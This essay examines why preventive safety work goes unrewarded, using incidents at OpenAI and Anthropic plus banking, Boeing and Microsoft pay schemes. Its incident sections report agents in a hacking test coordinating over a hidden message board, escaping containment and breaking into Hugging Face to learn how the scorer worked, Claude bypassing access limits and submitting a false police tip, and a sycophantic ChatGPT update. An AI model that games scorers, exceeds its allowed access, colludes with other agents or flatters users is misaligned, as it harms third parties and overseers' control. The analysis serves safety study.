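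Useless work also takes time from useful upkeep inside the company, and staff who spend their days on pointless checks may stop taking the important ones seriously. The people who run a programme know most about whether it works, but they may lose their jobs if they admit that it doesn't.

Baron and Hershey suggest re-examining a decision using only what the person who made it knew at the time. A company can make this easier by writing down, before the year begins, what each piece of preventive work should catch and which results would change a decision. If a monitor then misses every problem that staff plant to test it, a year without incidents is no reason to leave the monitor unchanged.

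## What incidents show about prevention, and what follows them

A company can learn more about its prevention from an incident than from a year without one, because investigators can look for the check that should have stopped the incident. But investigators also know the outcome, so the early warnings look clearer to them than they were at the time. Three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are documented well enough to compare which check failed, how long the company took to notice, and what it changed.

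### The flattering ChatGPT update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

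The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had written rules against sycophancy but no launch test to enforce them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for its models had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

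Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. But the update scored well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The company also uses such ratings to judge its user trials. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and then do well in the next trial.

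OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so even in hindsight it is hard to judge how much weight their unease about this one deserved. If they complained about every release, launching was a reasonable choice. The lack of a sycophancy test is stronger evidence of a preventable mistake, because OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and could have built a test for it.

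Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. It gave no figures for staffing or funding.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped from their sealed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

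The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or grasp its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
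| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of an internal service that agents had overloaded | Staff took the service offline and closed the known routes in, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, and on 20 July linked them to Hugging Face |

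OpenAI's staff and tools detected a good deal, but nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. Different people knew about different parts of the incident. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar situation before the Challenger disaster, when some people in the scattered teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from the seals.

OpenAI's monitors covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but the company acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they did not run on these evaluations. It had also switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking skill.

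The test itself needed upkeep. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, which the test's developers had included by accident. Someone could have removed the impossible tasks, but they would have had to work out which unsolved tasks were broken and which might reveal a dangerous new skill.

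The decision on 27 June is easy to condemn now. At the time, staff saw agents in a hacking test doing something that looked like hacking, which must usually be harmless. Even so, a person can be right about the odds and wrong about the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that one such alert in 200 precedes a break-in costing $20 million, and that pausing a test costs $50,000. Staff who never pause will be right 199 times out of 200. But pausing all 200 times would cost $10 million and avert a loss of $20 million. In general, pausing is worthwhile if

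probability that the alert is serious > cost of a pause ÷ cost of the harm it would prevent.

The probability here is 0.5%, above the 0.25% threshold. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that fits this reasoning. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

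OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter account published the same day it wrote "should" instead of "could". It also believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the monitors in its review to the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred, which may have made that behaviour easier to detect in the replay than during the incident. Someone also has to act on an alert, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test.

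OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR's independent investigators spent six days at the company studying what the agents did and why, but their assignment did not cover the company's response or planned fixes. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

In response, OpenAI paused a major form of training on the latest models it planned to release, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and put significantly more computing power into monitoring. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitors on every training run or evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It called the cost significant but did not publish a figure.

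### The false police tip

On 18 July, the day before OpenAI's last alert, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

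Loupia (2026) reported in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* that the error was discovered after two months. If that is accurate, about three more weeks passed before Anthropic told the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action. In other kinds, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a token, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and notified every government agency involved. It left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement.

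A model that made up its own tasks could reach live websites, and nothing stopped it from submitting a form to strangers. A false submission of some kind was foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted this particular website. The missing check was simple, since Anthropic could have used copies of web pages or blocked submissions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the incidents. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

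In August, after break-ins during other tests, Anthropic built a filter that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The filter also looks for unexpected internet access. Even if it had been running in July, it might well have missed the police form, because Claude was supposed to have web access.

Anthropic has had trouble finding past incidents even when looking for them. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had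 Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four cases and no others as serious.

### Why some incidents took longer to find

| Incident | Time from the harmful act to its discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | 3 days | Early usage and user feedback |
| Hugging Face break-in | 9 days | A security alert at OpenAI, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself |
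| False police tip | About 2 months | Anthropic found it and told the police |
| January break-in by Claude | About 7 months | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |

The delays seem to depend largely on who was affected. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery. Hugging Face noticed that someone was inside its systems, and its announcement gave OpenAI something to compare with its own findings. The police had no reason to connect one spam entry with an AI developer. A company that waits for complaints will be slowest to find harms that outsiders are unlikely to notice or trace, so internal monitoring is most valuable for those harms.

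Four incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. The table also leaves out incidents nobody has found yet, so typical delays are probably longer than the ones shown.

### How money and attention fade

After a serious failure, managers can spend on prevention without having to prove that the danger is real. This gets harder as time passes, especially because years without another failure can look like evidence that the spending is no longer needed.

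American spending on public-health emergencies went through this cycle. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, the main federal programme for helping states and cities prepare received about $940 million in 2002. By 2019 its funding had fallen to about $675 million, a drop of 28% before adjusting for inflation and roughly half after adjusting. When COVID-19 arrived the next year, Congress approved far larger emergency sums.

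The decline averaged about 2% a year before adjusting for inflation, so it could happen without anyone deciding that preparation had stopped mattering. Some of the decline may have been sensible, because a health department doesn't have to buy the same equipment or write its first emergency plan twice. But it does have to pay trained staff every year, and inflation reduces what a budget can buy even if nobody cuts it.

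No AI developer has published safety budgets over enough years to show whether the same thing happens at AI labs, but one OpenAI commitment provides a little evidence. In May 2025, after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Nearly 17 months later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception, so the commitment seems to have lasted. However, the cancellation came only about two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, when attention to safety was unusually high. A decision in a quieter year would be better evidence.

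Some changes made after an incident will probably last longer than others. Once a company has cut a test's access to the web, it stays off until someone asks to restore it. A required monitor uses computing power every day, so the company can always save some by narrowing what the monitor covers. Staff on loan from other teams are the easiest to lose, since their old managers will want them back.

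Funding also tends to go towards preventing a repeat of the most recent failure. OpenAI added sycophancy tests after a sycophantic update, and Anthropic restricted web access after Claude misused it. Both fixes are sensible, but the next incident may involve neither sycophancy nor web access. OpenAI recognises this and wants general methods that also work against kinds of misbehaviour it hasn't yet seen.

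### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson objects to waiting for failures at all. When he left OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error". According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), his main argument was that failures are inevitable under this approach and that their stakes grow as the technology becomes more capable. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing.

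The first part is close to a mathematical fact. If each release has a probability p of causing a serious failure, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n releases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each release has a 2% chance of failure (an invented value for p) and a company makes 20 releases a year, the chance of at least one failure is 33% in one year and 87% over five. The company can keep that chance from approaching 100% only by lowering p quickly enough, which learning from failures is supposed to do.

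Whether learning from failures is enough depends on how harmful the next failure would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose the lessons from one failure halve the chance of the next, while more capable models make the next failure three times as harmful. The expected harm per release is then 50% higher than before. Robinson's argument is strongest if harm grows faster than companies learn, and the worst accidents might leave no chance to learn.

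He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants by using layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. Constantin quoted him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

The comparison has limits, because a nuclear plant can run for decades on much the same design, while an AI developer replaces its models every few months. Careful industries have also learned from their accidents. Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying "checklists are written in blood". But they argue that many famous disasters came from hazards that people knew about beforehand and failed to act on, which supports Robinson.

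### What can be found only in use

In iterative deployment, a company releases models step by step and learns from how people use them. The best argument for it is that some failures are almost impossible to find any other way. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one example, and a tester would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 examples daily. Even with unlimited test conversations, testers would have to guess how people will use the model.

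OpenAI made a version of this case after the sycophancy episode, arguing that it cannot predict every problem and that real use helps it find subtle ones. Real use had also shown it, as no test of the model alone could have, that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had seen a year earlier.

But the flattery itself is a weaker example than it seems. It was common enough for OpenAI to recognise within days, and the company then began adding tests for it. OpenAI had lacked a measure of sycophancy, but it could have built one without millions of users.

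Learning from use is easier to defend when the harm is small, someone will notice it quickly and the company can undo it. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, though that does not undo whatever an unwell person did on the updated version's advice in the meantime. The Hugging Face break-in met these conditions much less well, since it hurt another company that had not agreed to take part. It also happened in an internal test, before any release, so it is weak evidence against iterative deployment. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that the same models would have been far less likely to attack outside systems if they had been running with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT.

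The agents' cooperation may have been hard to discover in small tests because it needed many agents working at once. That is a good reason to run large trials, but a developer can run them in an environment that can't reach anyone else's computers.

Constantin reported that OpenAI, in reply to Robinson, told Bloomberg about its security and monitoring work and said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. If the company does that, it will answer Robinson's worry about rising stakes. But the reply does not explain how OpenAI will identify that limit, which it discovered partly through an accident in July.

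### Whether existing methods would have been enough

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society. For effects on mental health, it recommends broad screening for unknown risks, followed by cautious, gradual release, as in clinical trials. Developers would still learn from use, but fewer people would be exposed to each mistake.

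They also write that "Many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They cite no cases or counts beside that sentence, so it is best read as the judgement of a large and well-informed group rather than a measurement. The closest support in their summary concerns child sexual abuse material and fake nude images. They consider the science there fairly mature and see the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. Elsewhere they call for new research on problems that current methods handle badly, such as models that recognise when they are being tested.

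The group met in May 2026, before the summer's incidents became public, but those incidents mostly fit its view. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy in 2025, and it could have run its existing monitors on ExploitGym. Anthropic could have kept Claude away from live forms. The Hugging Face case fits least well, because the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. Even there, an existing monitor might have caught the agents, and staff could have stopped the test in June.

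Hindsight makes accidents seem easier to prevent than they were. Investigators need to find only one method that would have stopped an accident, while a safety team beforehand has to choose among hundreds of possible checks without knowing which one will matter. The omissions in the three cases are still fairly hard to excuse, because the missing checks were ordinary and, as far as anyone can tell, would not have taken much work compared with the months of disruption that followed at OpenAI.

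## Which work earns promotion and pay

Companies tend to promote people who rescue troubled projects. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that the company's culture rewarded heroes: "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten." Repenning and Sterman expect senior management to fill up over time with such "war heroes", who favour can-do people like themselves when choosing the next leaders. The capability trap then becomes harder to escape, because the people who could change the promotion rules owe their careers to those rules.

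A senior manager gave Repenning and colleagues a similar account. Occasionally an engineer gets a late change through despite everything that could go wrong, and the company treats that engineer as a hero. Others who want to be heroes conclude that the company doesn't value testing months in advance.

Even a mild preference for rescuers compounds with each promotion. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of rescuers and careful planners, and a rescuer is 1.5 times as likely to win each promotion. Rescuers would then hold 60% of the jobs one level up, 69% two levels up and 84% four levels up.

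Rescuing a project takes skill, and a company sometimes needs it. But managers can easily see who rescued a project and rarely know who let it get into trouble, so an engineer who skipped the early work may get credit for the repair. Repenning and colleagues would stop project leaders from stepping in to save projects at the last minute. That rule is harsh, since some of those projects would fail. A milder rule would let people help but have the promotion committee ask how the project got into trouble.

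Both papers draw on in-depth case studies, but their evidence on promotion comes from interviews, not from counts of who was promoted. The interviews show what staff believed their companies rewarded, and those beliefs probably affect behaviour even when they are wrong.

### Work that nobody records

*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is visible or invisible by nature. People see it through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators change with the setting. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998) sums up three ways Star and Strauss's paper says work can disappear. Employers may treat the worker as a non-person, as they often do domestic servants. Skilled work may fade into the background, as nursing does. Or managers may see only numbers that stand in for the people and the work.

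The last of these is a particular risk in safety testing. An engineer might spend a week reading transcripts to check that a score is sound, and the team's dashboard would show only the same score as before.

Managers who can't see work may cut it without knowing what they are losing. Apple staff once showed the company's highly regarded library to a senior executive, who remarked that the engineers should already know everything in it. Apple closed the library shortly afterward, during budget cuts in the late 1990s.

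Looking closely at work that seems routine can lead to better results. US West, a telephone company, treated its operators' work as routine and built a partly automated enquiry system around a standard call. A researcher then found that operators did a lot of thinking to help callers with muddled requests. His team redesigned the system to account for this, and Nardi reports that customers and operators accepted it better than the first version and that it saved time on each call.

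Workers also overlook some of their own work. An anthropologist who studied AI researchers in the 1990s noticed that they described their jobs as programming and system design and left out the meetings that made both possible. An engineer writing her promotion case may also leave out the afternoon she spent persuading another team not to trust a broken test.

More visibility isn't always better, because recording work takes time and lets managers control it more tightly. If a monitoring team had to report how many alerts each person closed per hour, its work would be very visible, but people would probably read the alerts less carefully.

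### Who agrees to do it

Upkeep is often a job that everyone wants done but would rather leave to someone else. *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, 2017) examines who takes on such jobs. At a large American university, 3,271 academics received an email asking for volunteers to sit on faculty senate committees. Only 3.7% volunteered (7.0% of the women and 2.6% of the men). In a survey of 48 academics at another university, about 90% said that someone seeking promotion should put research papers and conference talks ahead of this committee work.

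Women might like committees more than men do, so the researchers designed a game in which that preference wouldn't matter. Students in groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. If nobody volunteered, each received $1. If someone did, that person received $1.25 and the others $2 each. Volunteering therefore paid more than letting the group fail, but less than letting someone else volunteer.

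Groups found a volunteer 84% of the time, usually in the last two seconds. Over ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times. In all-male and all-female groups, men and women volunteered equally often. This suggests the difference came from what people expected of one another, because if women were more willing to volunteer, they would have done so more often in those groups too.

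In another version, a fourth player saw photographs of the group and asked one member to volunteer. In mixed groups, a woman had a 39% chance of being asked and a man 27%. Women agreed to 76% of the requests and men to 51%.

The participants were students playing for a dollar or two, and nobody has published a similar study of an AI developer. But managers anywhere may ask the person they expect to say yes, and someone who repaired the shared test server last time is an obvious choice. That person could fall behind equally able colleagues just by being helpful.

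The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability* suggests assigning these tasks instead of asking for volunteers, and crediting them in annual reviews. Taking turns works well for simple jobs such as restarting a server, but deciding whether a test still measures anything takes experience with that test, so credit matters more for that work than rotation, which suits it poorly.

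### Neglected work in AI

In interviews published in 2021, 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa said that work on models brought publications, prestige and jobs, while work on data was hard to track and seldom rewarded. "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work," one said. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one chain of problems that began with poor data and grew worse later in the project, and some of these problems took two or three years to appear. Most of the practitioners worked at start-ups or universities, in fields such as health and farming, so their accounts are historical evidence and don't describe today's large AI developers.

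*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) compares datasets with other technical infrastructure. People don't notice a testing framework until it fails, and then they blame it. Meanwhile, companies value the product software and measure its worth in clicks.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025, and more than 120 report that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, so it only partly overlaps with preventive safety work. Companies often assign software engineers and data scientists to building models first. In several studies, practitioners said colleagues avoided responsible-AI work and chose projects with more resources.

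Companies have created more specialist posts since 2023, and more of their staff now see the work as important. But people in these posts still report having far fewer staff than the teams that build the models.

The complaint appears in 120 studies, so it is common, but that count doesn't measure how large the problem is. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

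### What software companies and AI developers reward

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) examines incentives, though mostly outside AI labs. It draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product management, all of whom used generative AI or built it into products. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, and 77% said it was unclear what responsible use meant. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

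Only 14% of respondents had done adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Those whose employers offered clear incentives were more likely to have done this testing or audited their AI tools. Incentives were not significantly associated with privacy precautions, which a person can take alone. This fits the idea that rewards matter most for work that needs other people's time. However, respondents reported on themselves, and companies that already run audits may be more likely to reward that work.

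Michael Lynch, a former Google engineer, gave a more detailed account in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018). He inherited an old data system, fixed its bugs and wrote tests for it, but a promotion committee turned him down because it couldn't see his effect on the company. The few figures he had even made his work look harmful. The bug count rose because he was finding bugs, and failures rose because he had made the system stop when something was wrong instead of passing on bad data. He then began choosing tasks based on whether they would help him get promoted.

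Nate Warfield, who had worked at Microsoft's security response centre, told ProPublica in 2024 that people working on its cloud products earned promotions by releasing new things, not by fixing security bugs. These two accounts come from former employees, and both companies have since changed how they review staff. Still, the accounts are consistent with the interviews in manufacturing.

There is even less first-hand evidence from AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic give many technical staff the same title, "member of technical staff", which hides rank from outsiders, and neither appears to publish its promotion criteria or results. David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI was about the pace of launches, not careers. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, its senior post for severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. OpenAI is evidently willing to pay a lot for at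 least one safety job, but the advertisement doesn't show whether engineers who repair the tests can be promoted as fast as those who build the models.

### When safety staff own shares

Many AI developers pay staff partly in company shares. A safety engineer may therefore lose money if she delays a launch. Take an engineer with $2 million in shares who finds a fault that would take a month to fix. If the delay would lower the share price by 2%, reporting the fault costs her $40,000. If launching with the fault carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cut the price by 40%, staying silent costs her an expected $8,000. Her shares reward reporting only if

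chance of an accident × fall in price after it > fall in price from the delay.

With these invented figures, the chance would have to be above 5%.

Shares are a better incentive than a launch bonus, which an employee would keep even if an accident happened the next day. They make her bear a small part of the company's loss, though none of the loss to outsiders. If most of her savings are in the company, she may also be especially afraid of a disaster. A launch delay doesn't always lower the share price, as with Anthropic's shares in November 2026. But if she can sell next year and the accident is likely to come later, her shares give her little reason to prevent it.

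Shares can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms let it threaten to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after press reports and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

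A developer could pay safety staff more in cash and less in shares. But if the shares rose tenfold, safety staff would be much poorer than the people who build the models, which could put good engineers off safety work.

### Paying the people who check a bank

Banks have tried to separate the pay of control staff, such as those in risk and compliance, from the business areas they oversee. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, called on banks to do this and to pay such staff in proportion to their importance. European Union law contains a similar rule, under which a trading desk's profits should not decide the bonus of the person who limits its risks.

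Some evidence suggests that strong risk functions help. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score included the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. But pay was only one of several items in the score, and cautious banks may also tend to pay risk officers well.

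A bank can follow the pay rule and still get the answers it wants from its risk staff. An internal test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. Kroll and colleagues report that the department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. Rising rates helped cause the bank's failure about two and a half years later. The Federal Reserve found that senior managers' pay had depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk, and that the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022. Paying the risk staff separately would have done little while senior managers earned more by ignoring them.

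The equivalent rule for an AI developer is that a manager should have no say in the bonus, promotion or ranking of a safety reviewer who can delay that manager's launch.

### Deferred pay and clawback

Deferral makes people wait for part of their bonus, and clawback lets the company take back money it has already paid. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board wanted banks to defer at least 40% of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years. From 2015, British banks had to be able to reclaim a bonus for seven years after awarding it.

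The length of time that pay covers matters because harm can appear late. If neglect causes an accident once in ten years on average, the chance of an accident is about 10% within the single year an annual bonus covers, 26% within three years, and 50% within seven.

The best evidence on how executives get around clawback comes from American companies that voluntarily adopted it to recover pay based on false accounts. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, found that these companies manipulated their accounts less afterwards. But they did more to raise profits through business decisions that clawback did not punish, such as cutting research spending, and the total amount of manipulation did not fall. At an AI developer, a clawback that applied only after a public incident might likewise encourage managers to keep incidents from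 becoming public instead of preventing them.

When the European Union capped bonuses relative to salaries in 2014, many banks also moved pay into regular allowances that they counted as fixed pay, which a company generally can't reclaim.

Boards sometimes claw back pay. Wells Fargo took back more than $100 million from two executives after its staff had opened accounts without customers' consent. But it acted only once the scandal became public, years after the practice began. Unless someone looks for failures, clawbacks will reach only the people whose failures become public.

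### Microsoft's security pay

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on security. A government review board had just called the company's security culture inadequate after hackers read American officials' email. From that July, a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus depended on security. Microsoft also made security a topic in every employee's performance review and told staff that it could affect promotions and pay.

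Including all employees is a strength, because it gives an engineer who fixes old flaws something to cite. The effect on executive pay is less impressive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and it fell by about half, to $5.2 million. The cut equaled about 7% of his total pay, which still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, mostly in shares.

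It's hard to say whether the scheme works, partly because Microsoft started many other security measures at the same time. The company has reported removing hundreds of thousands of unused applications, which is real preventive work. In July 2025, however, attackers broke into customers' SharePoint servers after Microsoft's first repair was incomplete, though that alone doesn't show that the scheme failed. There is no public evidence that staff have gamed it, but if everyone must describe a contribution to security, many people will find a way to describe their ordinary work as one.

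### Boeing's safety and quality bonuses

After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, Boeing changed its bonuses so that safety and quality would determine 60% of the annual score in its commercial aircraft division. Financial results had previously counted for 75%, and safety and quality had shared the rest with other operational goals. Employees also had to complete safety training to receive a bonus.

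The effect can't be separated from other changes at the time. The regulator capped 737 production and sent more inspectors, and Boeing soon had a new chief executive and a long strike. The incentive for each person is also weak. In a division with tens of thousands of staff, one inspector's extra care barely changes the score, while holding up the line over a defect annoys a supervisor the same day. If the score counts defects, reporting one may lower everyone's bonus. Bonuses for low injury rates have the same weakness.

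Boeing's earlier pay arrangements show how a reward for safety can become a reward for launching. In 2020 the company offered its incoming chief executive $7 million for reaching several milestones, including the safe return of the grounded 737 MAX to service. Some senators objected that this rewarded haste. He later lost the award because another aircraft, the 777X, was late.

Individual pay and lay-off decisions may matter more than the bonus formula, because a bonus for quality does little for an inspector whose boss can put her first in line to lose her job. Some Boeing employees approve their own company's designs on the regulator's behalf. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had changed how these employees were managed to make interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and lay-off rankings.

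### Whether a separate career track lowers status

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests giving launches and upkeep to different people, so that rewards for one don't draw effort away from the other. But upkeep may then become the track for people who couldn't get onto the better one.

HBOS, a British bank, needed rescuing in 2008, and a parliamentary commission later found that its risk function had low status. Successive heads of risk had little experience of managing risk and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank, which undermined the independence their job titles gave them.

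A separate group can also become an enforcement office that others resent. Repenning and Sterman describe a company that appointed "compliance managers" whose only job was to make engineers follow a new development process, even though the engineers' real problem was lack of time. Kroll and colleagues write that appointing an official critic changes little if the critic lacks independence or influence over decisions.

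Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, are a better precedent. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) says Google hires them to much the same technical standard as its product engineers and lets them hand a troublesome service back to the team that built it. This is Google's own account, and an outage costs the company money immediately, while a neglected safety monitor may not. But the example suggests that status depends less on whether the track is separate than on who gets the jobs and what they can refuse to do.

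An AI developer that wants a separate track should therefore use the same grades and pay as for research, and let people move in both directions without losing rank. It also needs some very senior people on the track. If the highest post is two levels below the head of model training, ambitious staff will see that the track limits their careers. Staff outside the track should still maintain what they build, because otherwise the specialists will have to fix other teams' broken tests.

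### A sample promotion case

For example, an engineer might spend a year maintaining 40 safety tests and then apply for promotion. In January, she and a manager from another team would write down what they planned to measure. In December, she would make five claims in her application.

| Claim | Evidence | How the committee can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are more reliable | An outside reviewer rejected the results of 9 of the 40 tests in January and 2 in December, using the same checklist | Ask another engineer to rerun five tests chosen at random |
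| She corrected a scorer that made models look too safe | The old scorer passed 21 harmful answers in a sample of 400, and the new one passes 3 | Have two people grade the answers without knowing which scorer passed them |
| Her work changed a decision | The launch team delayed a release by four days after seeing the corrected score | Read the dated messages and ask the head of the launch |
| She saved other teams time | They spent 30 hours a month on reruns in January and 8 in December | Compare the work logs with what those teams remember |
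| She used judgement | She retired six tests and wrote down why | Ask an expert who disagreed with one of the choices |

Her correction to the scorer is probably the best evidence of seniority. She found the fault by reading transcripts with good scores, which nobody had asked her to do, and the fault could have led the company to release an unsafe model.

She doesn't claim credit for a year without serious incidents, because a useless programme could easily have had one too. She also leaves out how many repairs she made. A committee that rewarded repairs would favour people whose tests kept breaking, so worse work in the spring would have earned her a faster promotion.

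Failed test runs doubled in March because she made the tests stop when a server was down, instead of recording a score of zero as they had before. The increase looks bad, but she predicted it in writing before making the change, so her committee can see that it was deliberate. Lynch's committee saw the same kind of figure and apparently took it at face value.

The committee may also be considering a product engineer whose new feature has two million users. Many of those people would have used the product anyway, so the number overstates the engineer's impact, though it looks more solid than anything in the table. The committee should ask both candidates what would have happened without them, and the engineer who corrected the scorer may well have the better answer.

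## Measuring prevention without waiting for accidents

Companies usually judge their safety by counting harm, such as injuries or incidents per year. These counts are lagging indicators, because they measure harm that has already happened. A leading indicator measures the state of the defences before harm occurs, for example by counting overdue repairs. When harm is rare, a lagging indicator depends mostly on luck, as the clean-year calculation showed for serious incidents. The same is true even in construction, where injuries are much more common.

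### Injury rates that are mostly chance

For about fifty years American companies have compared their safety using the total recordable incident rate. An injury is recordable if it happens at work and, for example, needs more than first aid or keeps someone off the job. The rate is

recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked.

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 1 means roughly one injury per hundred employees. Companies use the rate to choose contractors and judge managers.

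*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) using fifteen years of monthly figures from ten construction companies. It attributed 96–98% of the variation in the rate to chance and found no association between the rate and deaths. A company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate reasonably predicted its future rate.

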